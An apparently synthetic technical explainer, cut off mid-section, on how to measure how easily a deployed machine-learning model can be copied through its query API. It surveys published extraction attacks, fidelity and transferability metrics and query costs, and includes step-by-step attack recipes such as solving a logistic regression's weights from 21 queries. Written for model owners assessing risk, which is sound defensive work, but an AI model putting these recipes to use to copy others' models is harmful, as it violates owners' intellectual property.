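# Measuring how easily a machine-learning model can be copied before it is deployed

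## What model extraction is and what a measure of it must show

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries, without access to its stored weights. The original, or target model, usually runs on its owner's servers, and customers reach it through a web service that charges per query. An attacker sends inputs to the service, records the answers, and trains a second model, the surrogate, on the recorded pairs. Model extraction is also called "model stealing", and many papers call the target the "victim" or "teacher" and the surrogate the "substitute" or "student". Distillation also trains one model on another's outputs. Developers use it legitimately to compress a large model into a small one, but distillation without the owner's permission is a form of model extraction.

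The simplest attacks can copy a model without training the copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The conversion has a known inverse, so each probability the service returns gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. With high probability, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the whole model. The team tested the attack on Amazon's prediction service, against models trained in its own account. One attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Each copy agreed with its target on every test input.

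This kind of algebra rarely works on large neural networks, so the attacker trains a surrogate instead. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that the surrogate need not share the target's architecture. The attacker can take inputs from data much like the target's training set or from an unrelated dataset. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can generate artificial inputs and use the target's answers to refine them, which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls data-free extraction. Two quantities limit all of these attacks: the query budget, the maximum number of calls the attacker may make, and the data budget, the number of distinct inputs available to send.

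Attackers copy models for different reasons. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants to use an expensive model without paying for it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the original. For instance, a spammer with a private copy of a spam filter can test messages on it without the filter's owner noticing. A copy is also outside the original's access controls and usage limits, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that its holder can, among other things, fine-tune it for harmful purposes.

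### What a service returns

The output interface is everything the service sends back for a query. For classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, Jagielski and colleagues list five levels, from least to most informative:

- the label of the most likely class
- that label with the model's confidence in it
- the labels and confidence scores of the k most likely classes
- the confidence scores of all classes
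- the logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into confidence scores in its last step

Some services return an explanation with the answer. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes several kinds. Feature-importance scores measure how much each part of the input mattered, and a saliency map does the same for the regions of an image. A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a slightly higher income. An input gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Customers use explanations to debug, to audit, and to learn how to get a different decision next time.

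Language models return text, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely candidates for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that the interfaces to GPT-4 and Gemini gave probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service gave them for the top five, and the interfaces to GPT-5 and Claude gave none.

### Three goals that call for different measures

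No attacker can recover a neural network's exact weights from its answers alone. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Multiplying the weights and bias going into such a unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number, leaves the network's answers unchanged. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same answers, and an attacker cannot tell which set the network uses. Jagielski and colleagues set out three goals that remain possible in principle.

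The most demanding standard for a copy is functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the target agree on every possible input. Testing a sample of inputs can only disprove this. Jagielski and colleagues show that even with the weights of both networks, deciding whether they compute the same function is NP-hard, which means no known method is efficient in every case. Other evidence is therefore needed, such as how precisely the attack recovered the parameters. In Jagielski and colleagues' attack on networks with a single hidden layer, the recovered first-layer weights matched the originals to an average precision of 23 bits.

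Fidelity, a weaker goal, is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, on inputs from a chosen distribution. The choice of distribution is part of the measure. Someone who wants to know whether a particular record was in the target's training data cares about agreement on natural data, including outliers. Someone crafting adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) cares about agreement on altered inputs, which high agreement on natural data does not guarantee.

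Task accuracy, the easiest goal, is the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly. It is scored against true labels rather than the target's answers, and it means little unless the target's own accuracy is reported too.

Fidelity and task accuracy conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If a target is right 90% of the time, a surrogate that reproduces every answer has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while one that corrects every error has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. An attacker on reconnaissance would prefer the first surrogate and a thief would prefer the second, so a single figure for "extraction success" would hide the difference that matters to them.

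### Attacks with similar names

Breaking into a server and downloading a model's weight file is theft but not extraction, and query limits would not prevent it. Side-channel attacks, which infer a network's weights from the power consumption or electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it, also fall outside the definition used here, because the information does not come from the model's answers. Two other attacks target data rather than the model. Attackers use membership inference to try to determine whether a given record was in the training set, and model inversion to try to reconstruct a private record or a hidden attribute of one.

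The phrase "extraction risk" is the most likely source of confusion, because in work on language models it often means the risk that a model will reproduce passages of its training data. Liu and colleagues use it in this sense. They call a service (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker who can only query it needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to make it emit a protected sequence of l tokens. A high value of b means that the protected text is hard to extract, but it doesn't limit how well a surrogate trained on the service's ordinary answers would match the model.

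Copying a model sometimes exposes its training data too. Tramèr and colleagues found that a copy of a kernel logistic regression model reveals a good deal about individual training examples, because these models store some of those examples as part of their parameters.

### What an owner has to decide

Before release, the owner must choose which outputs to expose, whether to offer explanations, and how many queries to allow each customer. Restricting any of these makes the model less useful. A doctor or a loan officer may need the confidence score as much as the label, and a strict query limit drives away heavy users along with attackers. The choices are also hard to reverse, because a later restriction doesn't affect copies that already exist. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) add in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that the law currently protects models as trade secrets and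 that an owner has no legal means of protecting a model once it has leaked.

These choices depend on the size of an effect as well as its direction. Almost everyone in the field agrees that richer outputs make a model easier to copy, so the obvious precaution is to return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this precaution. Their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks, but for a variety of model types they still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of the input space. Whether a hundredfold increase is adequate protection depends on how many queries the attack needed to begin with. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that rate, going from 1,500 queries to 150,000 raises the cost of an attack from 75 cents to $75, which would stop hardly anybody. Going from ten million queries to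 a billion raises it from $5,000 to $500,000.

In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge that existing theoretical frameworks cannot yet quantify the fundamental limits of extractability. An owner therefore has to attack the model and measure how well the attacks work, or look for a property of the model that predicts this.

### Why a model has no extractability of its own

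The result of an extraction attack depends on the model, the output interface and the attacker, so extractability is not a fixed property of a model in the way that its size is.

Some models are much harder to copy than others because of the functions they compute. Jagielski and colleagues describe a family of small networks that output zero except in one tiny region of the input space, which an attacker has to find. If each input feature can take 256 values, as a pixel can, copying a two-layer network of this kind that is only 12 units wide can take on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about four billion. These networks are artificial and nobody would deploy one, but they show that no given number of queries is guaranteed to be enough for every model.

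The interface can matter just as much. Oksuz and colleagues, citing Milli and colleagues, report that an attacker can learn all the weights of a linear model from one query if the service returns the input gradient. Without gradients, the attacker needs many queries.

Jagielski and colleagues ran two attacks on the same image classifier, each with 250 queries. A surrogate trained only on the classifier's answers reached about 54% fidelity. A surrogate that also learned from images the attacker had but never sent to the classifier reached about 89%.

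A measurement therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Oliynyk and colleagues define knowledge as what the attacker knows about the target's training data, its architecture and the outputs it returns. They also urge researchers to report any pre-trained models the attacker can start from. In their scheme, capability is the number of queries the attacker can make, and the goal determines the metric. They reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly. Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the others from the experiments.

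Many papers describe the attacker's access only as "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the model. Oksuz and colleagues object that this term covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns full gradients, which reveal far more. They specify a setting by six items: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how the attacker obtains explanations, auxiliary data, and the query budget together with whether later queries can depend on earlier answers. Separating the attacker's knowledge from the interface is useful to a model's owner, who controls the interface but can only guess at what the attacker knows.

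### Four tests for a measure

A usable measure has to be repeatable. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) defines test–retest reliability as the extent to which measurements taken at different times stay the same, provided that the thing measured has not changed. A live service may not meet that condition, because its owner may update the model between tests. Scores can also vary because the surrogate's training depends on random starting weights, the order of the data and small variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly retrained a surrogate on the same answers from a classifier of clothing images. Even with every random seed set to match the target's, fidelity on test images reached only 93.7%. A measurement therefore needs several runs and a margin of error. Machine-learning papers often omit the margin of error. A review by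 Bean and colleagues, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it claims to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) divides construct validity into components, including content validity (the measure covers all relevant aspects) and convergent validity (it correlates with other measures of the same thing). Fidelity on ordinary test data can lack content validity. For example, a decision tree may have branches that no test input reaches, and a surrogate without those branches can still score perfectly.

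Raw task accuracy has a different weakness, in that a surrogate can score well without copying much from the target. In the largest experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the best surrogate of a commercial-scale image classifier was 64.5% accurate, but a model trained by the same method on the public labels of the same images, with no access to the target, reached 62.5%. Copying added two percentage points, and the rest came from the data and the training method.

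The owner also needs the score to predict what real attackers will achieve. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term predictive criterion validity for whether an evaluation score forecasts performance in deployment. This is the hardest of the four tests to apply to extraction measures. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend trying attacks on real services but list the obstacles: a successful copy may destroy the owner's intellectual property even if a researcher makes it, deployed models change without notice, and the tester may be unable to compute the surrogate's accuracy on the original task. Results do not always carry over even between laboratory datasets. An attack that queried the target with random noise worked on classifiers of handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

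Finally, scores for different models have to be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied success rates for another kind of attack on AI systems, but their argument also applies here. A success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. No sample size would make that comparison valid. It is the same mistake to compare one model's fidelity after 1,000 queries that returned probabilities with another's after 50,000 queries that returned labels.

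To compare how easily two models can be copied, an owner must keep the interface and the attacker the same, and to compare two interfaces, the owner must keep the model and the attacker the same. Even then, allowing the same number of queries may not make the comparison fair. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest relating the number of queries to the size of the target model or of its training set, since 10,000 queries is a lot for a small digit classifier but very few for a large network.

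## How closely the copy matches the original

Testers score a surrogate by running it and the target on the same inputs and counting. Let f be the target, g the surrogate, and x₁ to x_N the test inputs, with true labels y₁ to y_N. Oliynyk and colleagues name three scores that studies commonly use. With # meaning "the number of", they are:

- task accuracy = #{i : g(xᵢ) = yᵢ} / N
- fidelity = #{i : g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)} / N
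- transferability = #{i : f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)} / M

To measure transferability, the tester alters test inputs slightly until the surrogate changes its answer, keeps the M altered inputs xᵢ′ for which this worked, and counts how many also change the target's answer. This score matters most when an attacker copies the model for reconnaissance. All three formulas work only for models that pick from a fixed list of answers. Models that write free text require measures of text similarity instead.

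This form of fidelity compares only labels. If the target gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the labels agree even though the surrogate is much less certain. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.3 in this example. Jagielski and colleagues point out that membership inference benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence, which label agreement does not measure.

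A copy's outputs can be close to the target's even if its parameters are different. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters by solving a system with fewer equations than unknowns, so many different sets of parameters would have satisfied it. The copy's probabilities were still only about 0.001 away from the target's. When the team used the copy to reconstruct faces from the training data, the results looked the same as those from the original model.

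### Agreement without copying

Suppose the target and the surrogate each label 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, so both have a task accuracy of 90%. If there are only two possible labels, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Fidelity is therefore 100% if they make mistakes on the same 100 inputs, but 80% if they never make a mistake on the same input, because they then disagree on 200 inputs.

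Two models built separately, with statistically independent errors, would agree on 82% of the 1,000 inputs, including about 10 that both get wrong, even though neither copied the other. A reader who doesn't know this may find even the lower figure impressive.

In Jagielski and colleagues' largest experiment, a model trained only on public labels nearly matched the surrogate in both fidelity and accuracy. The surrogate, trained on the target's answers to 1.3 million images, had a top-5 fidelity of 96.24%, a lenient score based on a model's five most likely classes. The model trained on the public labels of those images had the same architecture and scored 95.11%.

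A lopsided mix of classes can inflate fidelity further. Suppose a fraud detector labels 95% of transactions as legitimate. A surrogate that calls every transaction legitimate has learned nothing about fraud, but its fidelity is 95%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic originally meant for comparing two human raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each model assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two models' proportions for each class and adding the products. For the constant surrogate this gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A surrogate that flags half of the transactions the target flags, and no others, has only slightly higher fidelity, at 97.5%, but its kappa is 0.66.

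Kappa removes only the agreement that comes from class proportions. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the two unrelated models agree on 82%. If both use each label half the time, their kappa is 0.64, because both have learned the same task. A tester therefore also needs a control, like Jagielski and colleagues' model trained on public labels. Kappa isn't among the three common scores that Oliynyk and colleagues name, or among the measures that Oksuz and colleagues found in attacks that use explanations. Those measures were fidelity, task performance, the number of queries and, in a few studies, how similar the surrogate's explanations are to the target's.

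Another option is to look only at the inputs that the target gets wrong, where a separately trained model is less likely to match it. Published scores rarely make this possible. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Jagielski and colleagues' target was 95.75% accurate, and their best surrogate after 4,000 queries had 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. Those figures are consistent with the surrogate reproducing anywhere from a sixth to more than half of the target's mistakes.

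### Which inputs to test on

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often the copy and the original agreed on two sets of inputs. The first was test data held back from the original dataset, which resembles what customers would send. The second was drawn uniformly at random from the whole range of every feature, to estimate the share of all possible inputs on which the two models agree. They found that 10,000 uniform inputs gave stable estimates. If the models agree on all 10,000, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of all possible inputs.

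The two sets can give very different results for a decision tree. A tree puts each input through a series of tests, usually on one feature at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose one leaf applies only when three features all fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges. It covers a thousandth of the input space, so about 10 of 10,000 uniform inputs would reach it. A surrogate that was wrong only at that leaf would still score about 99.9% on those inputs. But if half of real customers have such values, the surrogate would be wrong for half of real customers. Conversely, a branch that natural test data never reaches may cover a large part of the input space.

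Tramèr and colleagues ran into both problems when they copied public decision trees from BigML, a machine-learning service. Their attack changed one feature at a time and used the returned answer and confidence to recognise which leaf it had reached. If two leaves returned the same pair, the attack could miss the split between them. These are the results for two of the trees:

| Tree | Leaves | Leaves the attack could tell apart | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
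|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% | 100.00% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45% | 86.40% |

The spam copy disagreed with the original on about one test e-mail in eight, but appeared to match it perfectly on uniform inputs. The regions it got wrong must have been a tiny share of the input space but common in real mail. For the steak survey, the attack reached only a fraction of the leaves, and the copy did worse on uniform inputs than on test data. Which of the two copies looks better therefore depends on the test set. A second version of the attack, which left some features blank, raised agreement on test data to 99.70% for the spam tree and 100% for the survey tree.

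Researchers who copy trees still don't agree on which inputs to use. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, used both measures to test a system that warns owners of an extraction in progress. *TrEEStealer* (2026), which presents a side-channel attack, uses the distribution of the training data. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, tested on 3,000 uniform inputs and on a test set. They found the same trends in both and focused on the uniform results because, they argued, these better reflect agreement over the whole input space.

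Uniformly sampled test inputs are a sensible choice when the aim is to reproduce the target everywhere. They suit an owner worried about a competitor serving the same customers poorly, because the competitor's copy only has to work on the inputs those customers send. They are even less useful for image classifiers, since an image with random pixel values looks like static. Oliynyk and colleagues insist that accuracy and fidelity scores are comparable only when measured on the same test data.

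For trees, recent work has partly removed the need to sample. Khouna and colleagues' attack proves that a copy of a decision tree or random forest (a group of trees that vote) gives the same answer as the original for every input, provided that the service returns the nearest counterfactual for each query. The attack divides the input space into regions and closes a region only when the service finds no input in it with a different answer. The proof is complete when every region is closed. Tramèr and colleagues could already recover some single trees exactly, but only if the service's responses identified each leaf.

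### Why trained copies of neural networks fall short

Jagielski and colleagues' 2019 experiment with the clothing classifier shows how much chance limits how closely a trained copy can match its target. In some runs, the team gave the copy the same random starting weights as the target, the same random order of training data, or both. They ran each condition ten times and measured agreement between the two models on ordinary test images, adversarial examples, and images made of uniformly random pixels.

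| Test inputs | Both matched | Only data order matched | Only starting weights matched | Neither matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of examples. Many sets of weights fit the target's recorded answers about equally well, and the starting weights and batch order influence which set training produces. Two surrogates trained on the same answers therefore mostly agree on inputs like those they trained on but can differ on others. Where they disagree, the difference is due to chance, and the attacker can't tell which surrogate is right without querying the target again.

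Matching both sources of randomness didn't remove the problem, because small variations in graphics processors' arithmetic can grow over thousands of training steps. A real attacker would have a harder task than the one in this experiment, since the target's weights also depend on random choices that the owner has no reason to publish.

The table also shows that agreement on ordinary images is a poor guide to agreement on unusual ones. A surrogate that agreed with the target on more than 93% of test images disagreed on at least a quarter of the adversarial examples and a third of the random images. Even among ordinary images, the most typical examples of each class were the easiest to match.

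The 93.7% figure comes from one small classifier that was only about 90% accurate, so it is not a general ceiling. In a separate experiment on photographs of house numbers, the same team's best surrogate reached 97.61% fidelity to a target that was 97.36% accurate. The reason for the shortfall does apply more generally. Learned copies fill in the gaps between recorded answers partly by chance. The team also cites a theoretical result by Das and colleagues about deep networks with random weights. Learning methods that rely on aggregate statistics of the data, as ordinary neural-network training does, can copy such networks faithfully only with a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

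### Recovering the weights instead of training

To get past this limit, Jagielski and colleagues directly calculated the weights of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Along a straight line through the input space, the output of such a network follows a series of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attack has four steps:

1. Search along a line for the bends, each of which belongs to one unit.
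2. At each bend, measure how much the slope changes in every input direction. The changes are proportional to the weights going into that unit, so they give its weights up to a common scale and sign.
3. Use a few more queries to find out on which side of the bend the unit is active, which fixes the sign.
4. Solve for the last layer, which is now an ordinary system of linear equations.

The method doesn't use random starting weights, and its copies matched their targets far more closely than trained copies did. For classifiers of handwritten digits with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the labels differed on two images. The average error in the first layer's weights was 0.0000009 for one network, compared with 0.0025 for an earlier side-channel attack on a network of similar size.

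Precise weights did not guarantee high fidelity, however, so average weight error is a poor substitute for testing the copy's behaviour. About once in 10,000 measurements, the attack misjudged a slope and got one weight badly wrong. That also made the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its input, wrong, and a wrong bias affects every answer. In the worst case, the copy of a network with 128 hidden units had only 80% fidelity, although most of its weights were nearly exact. The team kept the recovered first-layer weights and used training to correct the biases and the last layer, which raised fidelity to 99.75%. This combined method gave 100% fidelity for networks with up to 100,000 parameters, 99.95% with 200,000 and 99.31% with 400,000.

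The attack by Jagielski and colleagues needed the target's logits as 64-bit numbers, far more detail than most services return. They acknowledged that returning only labels, or slightly altering the probabilities, would defeat it. It also didn't extend to deeper networks, because bends from different layers are hard to tell apart and small errors in the first layer grow in later ones. The results show how exact a copy can be under ideal conditions, but they don't predict how closely a large commercial model could be copied.

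### Why transferability scores can't be compared

Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made with their copies would fool the originals. The success rate was 100% for every network size they report, including the one whose copy had 99.31% fidelity. The transferability rate was therefore the same for that copy as for those with perfect fidelity, though all of these copies were unusually good.

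For ordinary copies, the score depends heavily on how the tester makes the adversarial examples. The two most common methods both use the surrogate to find changes to an image that would push the surrogate towards a different answer. The fast gradient sign method makes one large change, while projected gradient descent makes many small ones and keeps the total change within a limit. The tester sets the limit for both methods, called the maximum perturbation, and larger changes generally fool more models.

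Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings from 12 papers that reported transferability and found maximum perturbations ranging from 0.01 to 0.90. One paper used only 0.01, another only 0.5, and a third tried eight values between 0.05 and 0.90. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they usually do, a limit of 0.01 lets each pixel change by less than three of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image, which nobody would notice. A limit of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. A changed answer then doesn't necessarily mean that the surrogate and the target share a weakness, because the altered image may no longer show anything recognisable.

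Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the size of the perturbation may affect the score more than the extraction attack does, and that the published scores can't be used to compare attacks. Only a few of the 12 papers used matching settings. Two, for example, used projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.03, but a fair comparison would also need the same target and the same test images.

The choice of denominator can also change the result. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images, 600 fool the surrogate, and 300 of those also fool the target. The formula above counts only the images that fooled the surrogate, so transferability is 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 attempts would give 30% for the same copy.

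Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, even when neither model was copied from the other. To find out how much an extraction attack contributed, a tester would have to make adversarial examples with a separately trained model, using the same method and perturbation limit, and use the share that fool the target as a baseline.

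## How many queries a copy costs

The scores described so far apply to a finished copy. An owner who is setting query limits also needs to know how many queries an attacker must make to get one. Zhao and colleagues define query efficiency as the ability to gain the most information from the fewest queries, which captures the idea but gives a tester nothing to calculate. A more exact version is the smallest number of queries with which an attack reaches a stated fidelity:

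Q(φ) = min {q : F(q) ≥ φ}

An extraction curve plots F(q), the surrogate's fidelity after q queries, against q. Q(φ) is the number of queries at which the curve first reaches the required fidelity, φ.

Tramèr and colleagues published four points on one such curve. Their target was a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, which sorted census records into five classes and returned a probability for each.

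| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

On test data, 99% fidelity took between 2,225 and 4,450 queries, and 99.9% took more than 4,450. Using ten times as many queries as in the first row cut the disagreement from 1.83% to 0.04%, a drop that an owner could not have predicted from that row alone.

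Training is partly random, so a second run of the same attack would give a slightly different curve. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, allow for this by defining an attack as successful if, with probability at least γ, it makes at most q queries and produces a copy with an error of at most ε. A tester could apply this by running an attack ten times and reporting the number of queries by which nine of the runs had reached the error threshold. The definition also requires the attack to work on every model in a family, such as all linear classifiers with 20 features, which an owner protecting one model doesn't need.

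### When two curves cross

Suppose an owner runs the same attack on two models and gets these fidelities:

| Queries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 99% |

A looks much easier to copy after 1,000 queries, but B looks easier after 10,000. This could happen if A followed a simple rule in most cases but had many odd exceptions, while B was complicated but regular. Both rankings are correct, because A is more exposed to an attacker who needs only 85% fidelity and B to one who needs 95%. A paper that reported only one row of the table would hide the reversal.

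Tramèr and colleagues compared two attacks on linear classifiers that returned only labels, and found that the better attack depended on the query budget. Adaptive retraining trains a rough surrogate, queries the points about which the surrogate is least certain, and trains again. It did better with small budgets, and needed 827 queries on average to match the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. An older attack by Lowd and Meek searches along each dimension for the boundary between the two classes. It needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well, but was clearly more efficient with budgets large enough to search every dimension.

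### An exact case: 21 queries

For a few models, a tester can work out the cost on paper. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a logistic regression that uses 20 features. The model has 20 weights and a constant, so there are 21 unknowns. If p is the probability it returns, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The attacker chose the x values and can calculate the left-hand side, called the log-odds, from p. In the simplest attack, the attacker first sets every feature to zero, which leaves only b on the right. If the service returns 0.2689, the log-odds are −1, so b is −1. The attacker then sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. If the service now returns 0.6225, the log-odds are 0.5, so the first weight is 1.5. Nineteen more queries of this kind give the other weights.

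Any 21 inputs are enough, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. With only 20 queries, infinitely many models would fit the answers. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch. The number of queries needed does not depend on how many records the bank used to train its model. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

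Rounding turns each equation into a range. If the service returns 0.62, the true probability lies between 0.615 and 0.625, and the log-odds lie between about 0.47 and 0.51. Rounding hides more when the model is confident. For an answer of 0.99, the log-odds lie between about 4.2 and 5.3. An attacker can partly make up for this with extra queries, especially ones with answers near 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than adaptive retraining with labels alone.

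If the bank returns only "accept" or "reject", each answer reveals only whether the log-odds are positive. The attacker can no longer recover the model's confidence, because multiplying all 21 numbers by the same positive factor changes the probabilities but none of the labels. The attacker can still find the boundary between acceptance and rejection by taking one accepted and one rejected application, querying the point halfway between them, and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty repetitions locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. Twenty suitably placed boundary points determine the whole boundary, so in principle this attack needs about 400 queries instead of 21.

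### What active learning theory can and cannot say

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner uses earlier answers to choose which input to have labelled next. It is usually used to save money on human annotators. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that an extraction attack is the same process, except that the target model supplies the labels instead of a human annotator. The closest match is query synthesis, a form of active learning in which the learner can make up any input. If a query-synthesis method can learn a family of models with q queries, an attacker can use it to copy any model in that family with q queries.

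Choosing queries instead of sending random inputs can greatly reduce the number needed to copy a model. Suppose a model uses one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and accepts everyone above a hidden threshold. An attacker who sends random inputs needs on the order of 1,000 queries to locate the threshold to within 0.001, while one who keeps halving the interval needs ten. For linear classifiers with d features and a tolerated error of ε, the number of random queries grows roughly as d/ε, while the number of chosen queries can grow as d × log(1/ε). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many random queries, but only a fixed number of additional chosen queries for a given d.

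Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on a 64-feature classifier of handwritten digits and needed 900 label-only queries to reduce the error to 0.0001. This error is the distance between the two models' weight vectors after scaling both to length one, not a fidelity score. At that distance, the models would disagree on about 0.003% of inputs if inputs were spread evenly in all directions. Disagreement could be higher on real inputs, which may cluster near the boundary, and the team warns that its measure often has no direct relation to a copy's performance on real data.

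The theoretical bounds can also be far from the number of queries a good attack needs. Suppose the owner of the digit classifier flips each label at random 40% of the time. An attacker can send each query repeatedly and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this multiplies the number of queries by at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ), where ρ is the share of flipped labels, q is the original number of queries, and 2δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 900 queries and a 10% chance of failure, the factor is almost 2,000. In their experiment, a better algorithm needed 36,546 queries, only about 40 times as many as without noise. At Amazon's price, the noise raised the cost of the attack from 9 cents to $3.65, but it would also make the service wrong about 40% of the time.

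Results of this kind show that an attack exists, but an owner would rather know that no attack can succeed with fewer queries. Theorists have lower bounds, but these typically establish only that for every method there is some distribution of inputs on which it needs many queries. The owner's model and data may not be such a case. The number of queries needed also depends heavily on the individual model. Choosing the queries reduces it exponentially for some models, as described above, and hardly at all for others.

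Even upper bounds are largely missing for deep networks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study active-learning methods that track which models still fit the target's answers and stop when few remain. They say that the effect of a single query on that set is very complicated to analyse for deep networks, and leave the question to future work. Most of the theory also assumes that the attacker knows the target's model type. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked small neural networks using only labels, adaptive retraining gave little benefit over random queries. With an average of 108,200 queries per model, or 100 per parameter, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test data. The team suggested that adaptive methods might be more useful with larger budgets, but did not test this.

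### The budget allowed and the queries needed

When a paper reports 90% fidelity "with 50,000 queries", the attack may have needed all 50,000, or the researchers may only have stopped there. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attack requires from the query budget, which depends on the service's rules, the attacker's money or any monitoring system. In the 47 papers they reviewed, they could usually find only the largest number of queries used. They point out that an attack's performance may level off well before that number.

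The number of queries used in an experiment often has little to do with the model being copied. Most experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries, often more than 10,000, and very few used between 50,000 and 100,000. Attackers who send real images are limited by the size of their dataset, and CIFAR-10, the most popular dataset in the review, has 50,000 training images. Attacks that generate artificial images have no such limit and usually need millions of queries.

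Some counts leave out queries that a real attacker would have to make. An attacker may need to query the target to label a validation set, which is a separate set of inputs used to decide when to stop training. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting these queries too. Tramèr and colleagues' figure of 1,485 queries for one of Amazon's models includes the preliminary queries they used to work out how the service converted numbers such as age into categories.

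Real query budgets can be much smaller than those in the literature. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems by Grosse and colleagues. Outsiders usually could not query the model at all, but unlimited access was the second most common answer. Some systems allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also cite a monitoring system that can cut off a suspicious customer after about 100 queries. Limits like these would stop an attack that needs millions of queries, but not the 21-query attack on the bank.

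### Attempts to make the counts comparable

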